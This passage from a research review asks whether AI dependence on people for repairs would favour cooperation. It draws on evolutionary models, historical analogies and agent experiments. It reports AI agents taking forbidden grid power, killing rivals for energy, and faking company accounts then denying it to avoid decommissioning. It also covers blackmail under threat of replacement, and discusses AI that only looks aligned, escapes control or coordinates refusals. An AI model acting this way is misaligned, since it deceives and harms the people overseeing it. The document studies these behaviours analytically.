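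People managed this within 10 human generations in 52% of the runs, and under the model's assumptions they then kept growing. The paper describes two runs. The run in which people succeeded had five shared failures in the first human generation, and the run in which they did not had one. The early failures held back the AI population and gave people time.

Lo and Zhao chose the parameters behind the 52% to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate humanity's chances. They also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured as much alignment as people needed in 2.4% of them. Adding rewards worth 20% of normal offspring raised that figure to 36.4%. Making failures more common, targeting more accurate, alignment less of a disadvantage and the required share lower together raised it to 99.7%. The result therefore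 depends mostly on which ranges one considers reasonable.

Lo and Zhao cite an earlier model by Chakraborty (2026) that treats the relationship between people and AI as a mutualism, meaning that both species benefit. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* also starts from the premise that AI needs people for energy, maintenance and data. Its equations link human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty ran them from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a stable state with little benefit. The first figure is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% only by coincidence. AI dominated mainly when it was already highly developed at the start.

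Chakraborty builds mutual benefit into his equations, so his model can show when that benefit is stable but not why AI systems would keep providing it. Lo and Zhao try to explain this by letting lineages compete. Chakraborty's simulations are illustrations, not measurements. In his main comparison, a score for coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320 when he removed governance, and to 0.352 when he made it too strict. In the strict case, AI never came to dominate but developed too little to be of much use.

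### Alignment that depends on penalties

People today can influence AI systems more directly than by choosing which ones to restore, because they decide which models to deploy, fund and copy. Lo and Zhao represent this influence as a penalty, the fraction of offspring an instance loses when people judge it to be self-directed. Stronger penalties don't always help, because people sometimes judge wrongly and AI systems may have other ways to avoid the penalty.

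In the example, alignment reduces an instance's growth by 10%, and people misjudge 10% of instances. A self-directed instance can look aligned, which reduces its growth by 15%, or spread through channels that people don't control, which reduces it by 20%. The table gives the growth of each type as a fraction of normal growth.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
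|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuinely aligned instances do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a lower penalty, instances that ignore people do better. With a higher one, aligned instances lose so much from mistaken judgements that instances which only look aligned overtake them. Fewer mistakes would widen the range at both ends, so better evaluation may do more good than harsher punishment.

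To restrict AI, people also need to be able to manage without it. Maintaining that ability slows their growth and helps them only when AI systems fail. Lo and Zhao give an example in which independence reduces people's growth by 30% and alignment reduces an AI's growth by 20%. People can impose a penalty of at most 50%, which shrinks as fewer of them stay independent. Even if they never misjudge an AI, enough of them stay independent for aligned AI to prevail only if the chance of a serious AI failure is above 12% in each human generation. More reliable AI could therefore leave people less able to control it.

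When penalties end, the aligned share moves towards whatever the remaining incentives favour. If people then restore instances at random and offer no other rewards, aligned instances still have a disadvantage in every normal generation, and nothing offsets it. If that disadvantage is 5% and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. With the 10% disadvantage in the worked case, it would fall to about half a percent.

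The decline can be much slower if people still target their help, or if few self-directed instances are left when the penalties end. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share over the first human generation was at least 0.87, but it eventually fell close to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, typically after 12 to 45 human generations. In the last case, people needed an aligned share of one third to survive, so they could have spent decades with AI systems that seemed well behaved but were slowly becoming too harmful.

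Most of the survival results leave out this delay because they assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), finds that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the favoured type is rare at first. Adaptation is faster if systems pass on what they learn, and faster still if they generate and test new versions of themselves. But if they test those versions against the wrong goal, trying more of them leads to the wrong behaviour sooner.

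Learning can also make good behaviour last longer. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that learns from people's rewards when to follow a rule, and then trains in a setting that rewards only finishing the task. If the agent remembers all its experience, doubling the earlier learning roughly doubles the later training needed to undo it. An agent that forgets old experience loses the habit of following the rule sooner.

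## Comparable dependence among states, rulers and species

Nobody has yet observed a population of AI systems grow or shrink with the help people choose to give it, so Lo and Zhao had to assume how each side would behave. States, governments and root bacteria have depended on others for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. These cases can show that a mechanism has worked somewhere, for example that a country went to war because it expected to lose its supplies, but AI may lack whatever made the mechanism work there. They are most useful when we can identify the conditions behind an outcome and ask whether an AI would meet those conditions.

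### States that expect to lose their supplies

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in the journal *International Security*, sets out the two main positions. Liberals hold that interdependence promotes peace because it makes war more expensive. Realists see it as a weakness that may lead a state to seize the resources and markets it needs. Considerable evidence supports both positions.

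Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War* that relying on trade can encourage peace or war, depending on what a state expects. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, but one that expects its partner to cut it off has a reason to fight while it still can.

The effect of expectations is greater when a state depends more on trade. Let q be the chance that trade continues, B what the state gains if it does, and L what the state loses if supplies stop after its economy has come to rely on them. Staying at peace is then worth

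qB − (1 − q)L.

Suppose, with invented values, that B is 10 and war is worth −5, which makes war a bad choice in normal times. If L is 20, peace is better for the state only when q, the chance that trade continues, is above one half. If L is 5, peace is better whenever trade has any chance of continuing.

One of Copeland's cases is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, which in effect stopped the shipments that summer by freezing Japanese assets. Japan's leaders had to decide what to do before their stocks ran out. Many of them thought they would probably lose a war, but they attacked anyway because they cared so much about Japan's position as a great power.

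In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), Benjamin Fordham makes the most detailed criticism of Copeland's book. Copeland lists 40 periods of crisis and war involving great powers between 1790 and 1991, and claims support for his theory in 86.7% of them. Fordham objects that this selection leaves out great powers that traded and had little or no conflict, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often fear of losing trade leads to war. Fordham also points out that assassinations had helped bring uncompromising men to power in Japan, and that other leaders might have decided differently. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that studies like Copeland's don't trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international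 system, which makes the theory harder to apply.

An AI that expects people to keep repairing it is like a state that expects trade to continue, and expecting to be replaced is like expecting an embargo. In the earlier breakaway calculation, the threat of replacement made cooperation less valuable to the AI. Copeland's theory suggests that this threat could be more dangerous if the AI depends heavily on people and could get its supplies by force. Japan could hope to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, but an AI that is about to lose its technicians gains nothing from fighting unless it can then force them to work, use robots or find somebody else to repair it. Fordham's point about Japan's leaders also applies, since two AI systems that expect replacement may respond differently if their goals differ.

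Copeland also describes a "trade-security spiral", in which worry about a partner's reliability leads states to depend less on each other, which causes further worry. Similarly, an AI that expects its company to retire it might stockpile spare chips. If the company notices and restricts the AI's access to hardware, the AI has better evidence that the company plans to retire it. A credible promise to maintain the AI might prevent such a spiral.

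### Governments that don't need their citizens

A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has reasons to look after them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need explains much of what modern states do for people. A state needs educated workers to compete economically, which gives it a reason to build schools, and its need for a motivated army drawn from the general population gives it a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow him.

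Governments funded by oil offer a partial test because they need little money from taxpayers. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy. The results are mixed for oil producers that were already democracies.

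In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the effect. They argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. Using data going back to 1800 and controlling for those differences, they found no general tendency for oil to keep countries authoritarian.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the producers, and five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began collecting oil profits that had mostly gone to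 foreign companies. If this is right, oil didn't free rulers from depending on their citizens until the rulers also controlled the money. This explanation is less certain than the difference in rates, because other things also changed around 1980 and almost all the research is observational.

A government can stay authoritarian and still look after its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had the same autocratic ruler for decades and resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's figures also make it hard to accept the claim in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that most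 people there live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference between the two countries by arguing that autocrats provide more welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Norway had a different protection, because it was already a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Governments can therefore have reasons to serve people whose labour and taxes they don't need, but judging by the oil states, these reasons are often weak.

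Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce rulers' need for citizens more than oil did. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from the profits. AI could also take over much of the work of police and soldiers, so rulers would have less to fear from an officer who refused to fire on a crowd. Citizens could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They allow that people might stay rich for a while through company shares or government payments while losing control over what the economy produced.

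Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the similar incentives of states and companies that earn their money from AI. They expect these incentives to be stronger than the ones oil creates, because people still have to run the wells and oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries. They also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because AI surveillance could detect most threats and drones could defeat an uprising.

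Both works describe human institutions that stop needing people, whereas an AI that depends on people for repairs still needs them. The closest comparison is with the workers an oil state cannot do without. According to Drago and Laine, such a state invests only as much as it takes to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. An AI that acted similarly might look after only the mechanics in its power stations.

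### Masters who needed their workers

Needing workers can also lead to worse treatment than ignoring them would. The United States census of 1860 counted nearly 4 million enslaved people. Cotton plantation owners depended on enslaved labour, which gave them a financial reason to keep healthy workers alive, but also to stop them from leaving and to hunt down those who ran away. Several southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and a federal law of 1850 required free states to help return those who escaped.

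Medieval Europe shows that a labour shortage can lead to different results. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's population in the 1340s, so landowners had a greater need for the surviving workers. In 1351 Parliament passed a law that capped wages at pre-plague levels and punished people who refused to work for them. Wages rose anyway over the following century, and serfdom declined. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about why, but much seems to have depended on whether peasants could leave for another lord and whether the lords could act together to stop them.

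Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that relied on people still committed atrocities, including genocide. They add that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Such a collapse can take a very long time. Slavery lasted more than two centuries in what became the United States and ended in a war. An AI that needed technicians could likewise keep them fed, watched and unable to quit for as long as the arrangement worked.

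### Emerson's account of power and dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a way to explain why an owner who depends on workers can still dominate them. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants something the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get that thing elsewhere. Power is the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other. His central claim is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

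Pab = Dba.

A plantation owner depended on enslaved workers as a group but could usually replace any one of them. The owner controlled each worker's food and shelter and could beat her or sell her away from her family, and the law blocked most of her alternatives. She therefore depended on the owner far more than the owner depended on her, which gave the owner power over her. The comparison with AI likewise depends on what people need from the AI and what it could do to them, as well as on its need for repairs.

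Emerson's own example is of two children who have only each other to play with and will probably take turns. If one makes friends with a new child, the other needs the friendship more than the first does and will gradually give in more often, although neither child has become stronger or less friendly. Similarly, an AI could gain power over its repair company if a second company opened nearby.

Emerson lists four ways to make a relation more equal when B depends on A more than A depends on B. If B is an AI and A is the people who repair it, the four ways work as follows.

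1. B can come to want A's help less. An AI might attach less importance to staying on, for example because a successor could pursue its goals.
2. B can find the same help elsewhere. An AI might use repair robots or persuade a second company to maintain it.
3. B can make A want more from the relation. Emerson's example is giving A status or praise, which costs little. An AI could be more useful to its operators, or flatter them.
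4. B can stop A from getting what it wants elsewhere. Emerson compares this to workers who form a union so that an employer has to deal with them together. Several AI systems could agree to refuse work unless people kept them all running.

Only the first two reduce an AI's need for people. The other two leave that need unchanged but make it harder for people to withhold repairs, as with the hospital that can't manage without its scheduling system. An AI could therefore become more powerful without becoming more self-sufficient. People can use the same methods when they are the weaker party, for example by keeping a rival system in service or practising how to do without AI.

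The weaker party may also change its values so that the stronger one's demands bother it less. Emerson calls this "cost reduction" and separates it from the other four responses because it can make a relationship last longer without making it more equal. For example, an AI could be trained not to mind being interrupted, but it would still need repairs as much as before.

Emerson reports two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about it, and less when other groups accepted them. These findings fit his definition of dependence, but they come from small groups of people. He thought the choice among the four methods would depend on the details of each case, and he left it open. His account can help identify an AI's options, but we would need to know the AI's goals and circumstances to predict which one it would take.

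### Soybeans that penalise unhelpful bacteria

Soybeans depend partly on rhizobia, bacteria that live in small swellings on their roots called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy, and one plant usually houses several strains, so a strain that saved that energy could live on food the plant produced with nitrogen from the others.

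In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues tested whether soybeans penalize rhizobia, the bacteria in their root nodules, for failing to supply nitrogen. They replaced the air around a strain that normally fixes nitrogen with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that it had no nitrogen to fix. They did this with whole plants, half of a plant's root system and individual nodules. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about 50%. The researchers also found that less oxygen reached the nodules that supplied no nitrogen, which may explain the drop.

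The smaller-scale experiments showed a difference between two halves of the same root system. This helps rule out the explanation that a whole plant without nitrogen might grow badly and have less food for any of its bacteria. The experiment also used a strain that was able to cooperate, so the plants were responding to the nitrogen they received rather than to an inherited mark of an unhelpful strain. This response doesn't require a plant to know or intend anything.

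If the plant halves the reproduction of bacteria that fix no nitrogen, a strain that stops fixing it gains only if the energy it saves would otherwise more than double its reproduction. If the plant fed every nodule equally, a saving of 1% would be enough for the strain to spread. The plant and the bacteria need each other just as much in both cases, but their mutual need favours cooperation only when the food a strain gets depends on the nitrogen it provides. Targeted restoration has the same role in Lo and Zhao's model.

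Later experiments support parts of this account. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, found that the penalty's severity varied with how much nitrogen the bacteria fixed. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, found that a different legume both reduced its support for unhelpful bacteria and activated its defences against them. But according to the review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, it is less clear that plants actively penalise poor nodules than that they form more and larger nodules with strains they prefer.

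Unhelpful bacteria may also escape a penalty by sharing a nodule with helpful ones. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, about 40% of nodules on plants given both kinds contained both, and in those nodules the mutants that could not fix nitrogen did better than the normal bacteria. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) found in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* that peas penalise whole nodules rather than single cells. A company that can restore only an entire fleet of AI copies has a similar problem, because it cannot withhold restoration from the unhelpful copies alone.

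A plant also has its own reason to impose the penalty. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues use a model to show that plants can benefit from giving more resources to better partners. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, the people who check AI systems share the benefit with those who don't. A hospital that chooses the most reliable AI for its own patients is in a position more like the soybean's.

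### Shared conditions and where AI differs

Dependence favours good treatment in these cases when cooperation is likely to keep the supplies coming and the dependent party has no easy substitute for them. The suppliers must also be able to refuse, which enslaved workers could seldom do safely, and the refusal must hurt whoever failed to cooperate. A technician who can quit and works for a company that can choose between AI systems could meet most of these conditions today. AI has three abilities that could change this.

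Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to develop and cannot be copied directly, whereas an AI can run as many copies as the available computers allow. A ruler has to worry that some soldiers will refuse an order, but copies of one AI may all obey it. Workers who want to strike have to find each other and agree on terms, while copies with the same goals might coordinate much more easily. Deleting a single copy is also a weak penalty when others remain. Copying does help people in one way, because they can test a single copy repeatedly and learn something about all the others.

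AI can also change much faster than the societies around it. Kulveit and colleagues write that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan move towards democracy after two generations. Developers can retrain an AI in far less time than a person takes to learn a trade, and a line of AI models may go through dozens of generations while a government revises its labour laws. Norway's experience suggests that people would do better to build the institutions they want before AI stops needing their help, because the oil states that tried to reform afterwards had less to bargain with.

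Finally, an AI may be able to redesign itself to depend less on people. It might rewrite its software to run on fewer chips, or design robots to replace its technicians. Japan couldn't make its warships run without oil in 1941, and a bacterium can't redesign itself to need less food from its host. But people can also redesign the AI, whereas soybeans can't redesign their bacteria and citizens can't redesign a ruler. People might train the AI to care about them for their own sake, or to accept being switched off, so that its good behaviour depended less on its need for repairs. An AI that could modify itself might later undo that training, although it would have a reason to keep the training if it had come to share those aims.

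## Experiments with AI agents whose survival is at stake

To study how an AI treats people when it might stop running, researchers have placed language-model agents (models that choose one action after another) in simulations where their battery runs down or they discover that their operators plan to replace them. The results depend heavily on the goal the researchers gave the agent. If an agent is told to survive and harms people to do so, it has followed one instruction at the expense of others. This shows how well its training restrains it, but little about whether it would have tried to survive without that instruction.

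### Four agents and a forbidden power grid

In DECIDE-SIM, a simulation from *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of the same model spent 13 turns in a simulated building. Each agent used one unit of power per turn and shut down permanently if it ran out. It could draw up to 5 units a turn from a small shared battery, or go to another room and take 10 units from the city grid. The instructions made survival each agent's primary goal. They also included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that taking its power was forbidden and directly harmed people.

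An agent needed 12.5 units to last the game. In the scarcest setting, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive by taking 2.5 units each. In the other two settings, each agent started with 15 or 30 units and could survive without taking any. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times in each setting. Further tests on two of the models brought the total to 570 runs. The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents took power from the grid.

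| Model | Starting with 30 units each | Starting with 10 units each | Agents surviving when they started with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
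| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |

Mohammadi and Yavari describe three overlapping types of behaviour. "Ethical" models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever used the grid. "Exploitative" models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, used it heavily even when they had more than twice the power they needed. "Context-dependent" models used it more when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B was both exploitative and context-dependent. Five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid significantly between plenty and scarcity, although Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B only went from never using it to using it about once a run.

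The need to survive explains little of the heavy use. In the scarcest setting, each agent could have lasted the game by using the grid once, for a total of four uses per run, but the Gemini 2.0 Flash agents averaged 36. In one log, an agent with 16 units on turn 5 called its power "dangerously low", though it already had enough for the rest of the game. This looks more like bad arithmetic or a habit of stockpiling than a careful plan to stay alive.

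The agents could also give each other power, but in the scarcest setting eight of the 11 models never did. GPT-4o-mini did so most often, 1.6 times per run. Mohammadi and Yavari see this as a basic limitation of the models, but the rules may have contributed. Both agents had to be at the same table, moving there took a turn, and the instructions included a warning that every turn spent talking used precious power. Giving was also unnecessary if everyone took a fair share of the battery. If two agents took 5 units each, the battery was empty and the other two shut down. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agents left the grid alone but divided the battery poorly, and fewer than half survived.

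Mohammadi and Yavari then gave a simulated sense of guilt to two of the models that had used the grid most. For a few turns after an agent used the grid, the description of its situation included a line saying that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. A similar line about satisfaction followed cooperative behaviour. In the scarcest setting, Gemini 2.0 Flash cut its use of the grid from 36.0 times per run to 8.2, and Qwen 2.5 72B from 31.3 to 6.9. Some agents apologised or tried to give power away. With only the satisfaction line, Gemini still used the grid 33.1 times per run, so the guilt line accounted for most of its drop.

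The paper argues that guilt works better as feedback after the act than as a standing instruction, because an agent that knows it will feel guilty can plan to take the power now and atone later. The results support this for Qwen, which used the grid 20.8 times per run with the standing instruction. Gemini used it 8.5 times with the same instruction, about as often as with feedback. The feedback was only a line or two of text, but it changed both models' use of the grid more than the difference between plenty and scarcity did.

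DECIDE-SIM tests whether agents leave a power grid alone when they have no selfish reason to. The people in it supplied no repairs, cutting the power to a hospital did the agents no harm later, and the grid never ran out of power. If the blackouts had kept the agents' own technicians from working, the agents would have had a selfish reason to leave the grid alone.

### Killing for energy, and a sentence about a game

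In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures compete for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and an agent that ran out died. The instructions listed what an agent could do, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing another agent to take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents to survive, but the rules about energy, death and killing were a fairly strong hint that they should.

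In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of it. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps, and killing the other would roughly double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the five that never attacked.

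Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly disappeared when an added sentence described the situation as a game. That could be right if the model took death in a game to be less real. But the added sentence didn't change the energy, the rules or how an agent could die, and one might equally expect a player to kill more readily in a game. An agent that consistently aimed to survive as long as possible in that world would have had the same reason to attack in both versions. The change seems easier to explain if GPT-4o was continuing the kind of story it had been given, since a starving survivor in a story may well kill, while a participant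 in a simulation may behave differently.

The evidence is also weak. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials of each version, with GPT-4o attacking in five trials of one version and one trial of the other. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

Another test set survival against an assigned task, which was to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when poison lay in the way. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time despite the poison. Masumori and Ikegami describe the refusals as putting survival before the task. However, the agent was warned that it would die soon if it stepped on the poison, but was not told whether it would reach the treasure first. If it expected to die on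 the way, going would not complete the task, so by Omohundro's argument, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would refuse.

Masumori and Ikegami hope that survival pressure could eventually make AI cooperative, because agents that share society's values would get more resources and support. This idea resembles targeted restoration in Lo and Zhao's model. Masumori and Ikegami's simulation doesn't test it, since energy appeared on the grid regardless of how the agents behaved.

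In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of values in a similar world. They put 25 agents based on GPT-4o in a community and removed any agent that couldn't consume enough resources each day. Steering the agents away from benevolence made the population collapse quickly, while steering them towards it restored stability. The agents needed resources just as much in both cases, so this need alone didn't determine how they behaved.

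### Faked accounts and hidden answers

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the threat of replacement instead of a falling battery, so the agent's survival depended on people's ability to shut it down rather than on their repair work. In the case study, an agent prepared five years of accounts for a company. According to its instructions, the board would decommission it and buy another product if the company kept losing money. The instructions also included a secret note that nobody monitored changes to the raw data.

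The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. All four models reported the profits correctly. By the fifth year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in two of five. They often altered the original data to match. When questioned afterwards, GLM-4.5 admitted this and the others denied it. When warned that the agent would also lose its position for dishonest reporting, GLM-4.5 stopped faking the accounts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro faked them in every run.

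The threat mattered only in years when the company lost money, but in those years an agent might also fake a profit to please the board. A version of the experiment with losses but no threat would separate this motive from self-preservation. The models' written reasoning offers some evidence for self-preservation. For example, before faking the final year's figures, the DeepSeek agent wrote that this would let it keep its job.

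Lu and colleagues also built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 test cases that combines 20 fields of work, 10 roles for the AI and 5 kinds of crisis. In each case, the AI chooses between a lawful, ethical option that may lead to its shutdown and one that keeps it running but harms society. The description of the harmful option stresses that nobody is likely to find out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the cases. Human checkers judged 84.4% of them valid, and the researchers corrected the rest.

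The researchers asked 20 models to answer each case twice, once with "superficial thoughts" to show users and once with "true inner thoughts" that nobody would ever know. The table shows how often some of the models chose the harmful option in each answer and how often they refused to choose.

| Model | Harmful choice shown to users | Harmful choice in hidden answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
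| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

These figures may not show what the models really intended, because asking for both a public answer and a secret one encourages a model to make them different. When Lu and colleagues asked three smaller models for only one answer, the rate of harmful choices fell from 45.9% to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.8% to 8.2% for Qwen3-8B, and from 14.0% to 6.3% for a small DeepSeek model. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out a model's real thoughts, and that their two-answer format itself tends to produce malicious answers. The case study is better evidence of what a model might do, because those agents actually changed the files.

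To investigate causes, Lu and colleagues examined the internal activity of the three smaller models. They identified a pattern associated with self-preservation, called a persona vector, though they don't claim that the models have a personality. The pattern was stronger when a model chose the harmful option. Adding it while a model wrote its answer made harmful choices more common, and subtracting it made them less common, so the pattern influences the choice, at least in these models. It could still represent a familiar theme from stories about machines rather than a goal the model holds across situations.

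They also tried adding text to the single-answer version. One addition told the model that its mission mattered most, and that after a shutdown it could no longer help anyone and would be a "useless entity". This raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%. Stressing the model's benefits to society raised it only to 14.6%, and asking the model to put long-term benefits first raised it to 17.5%. The mission text comes close to Omohundro's reasoning that a system that has stopped can't pursue its goal. But it also insults the model, and we can't tell which part had the effect. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was much smaller, with a rise from 4.1% to 9.9%.

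### Blackmail under threat of replacement

The best-known result of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", a model managed email at a fictional company. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry, but didn't tell it to survive. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

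Some models still used blackmail when they read in the messages that their replacement would have the same goal. By Omohundro's argument, an agent has little reason to resist replacement in that case, since an equally capable successor would achieve as much.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this behaviour. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the model was imitating those portrayals more than calculating how to survive, and such a model might resist shutdown whether or not it needed anyone to repair its hardware.

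Training has since changed this behaviour a great deal. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on invented situations similar to the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also tried training a model on examples of advice about difficult situations in which the AI itself didn't face the dilemma. This produced the same improvement on the test with about 3 million tokens (pieces of words), about a 28th as many as the earlier method used. The model also did better on a broader assessment.

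Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on people for power and repairs just as Claude Opus 4 did, so a change in that dependence can't explain its lower blackmail rate.

Newer models can have a low rate of blackmail and still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. An agent could do any of these even when its survival isn't at stake. Most of the models in the other studies date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been superseded, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

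### Machines built with bodily needs

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that really are vulnerable, unlike a language model, which only reads that its battery is low. Such a robot might have a soft body that can be damaged. It would also have to maintain homeostasis, as living things do, by keeping conditions such as its energy level within the range in which it can function. Man and Damasio thought that this kind of machine would have something at stake in its own actions, and that states resembling feelings could guide its choices.

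Vulnerability gives a machine a reason to look after itself, but not necessarily anyone else. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used simulations to find out what more it would need. They trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to take the actions that earn the most reward. Each agent had a drive, D, that measured how far its energy was from the ideal level. Its reward at each step was

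β(D_t − D_{t+1}),

where β is a positive constant, so the agent earned reward by bringing its energy closer to the ideal.

The simplest simulation copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

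Yoshida and Man compared four versions. A possessor whose reward depended only on its own energy rarely passed food. Letting it see its partner's energy made no real difference. It did share when its drive also included half of its partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

The agent passed food often and somewhat indiscriminately when it couldn't see its partner's energy level. When it could also see that level, it learned to pass food mainly when its partner's energy was low.

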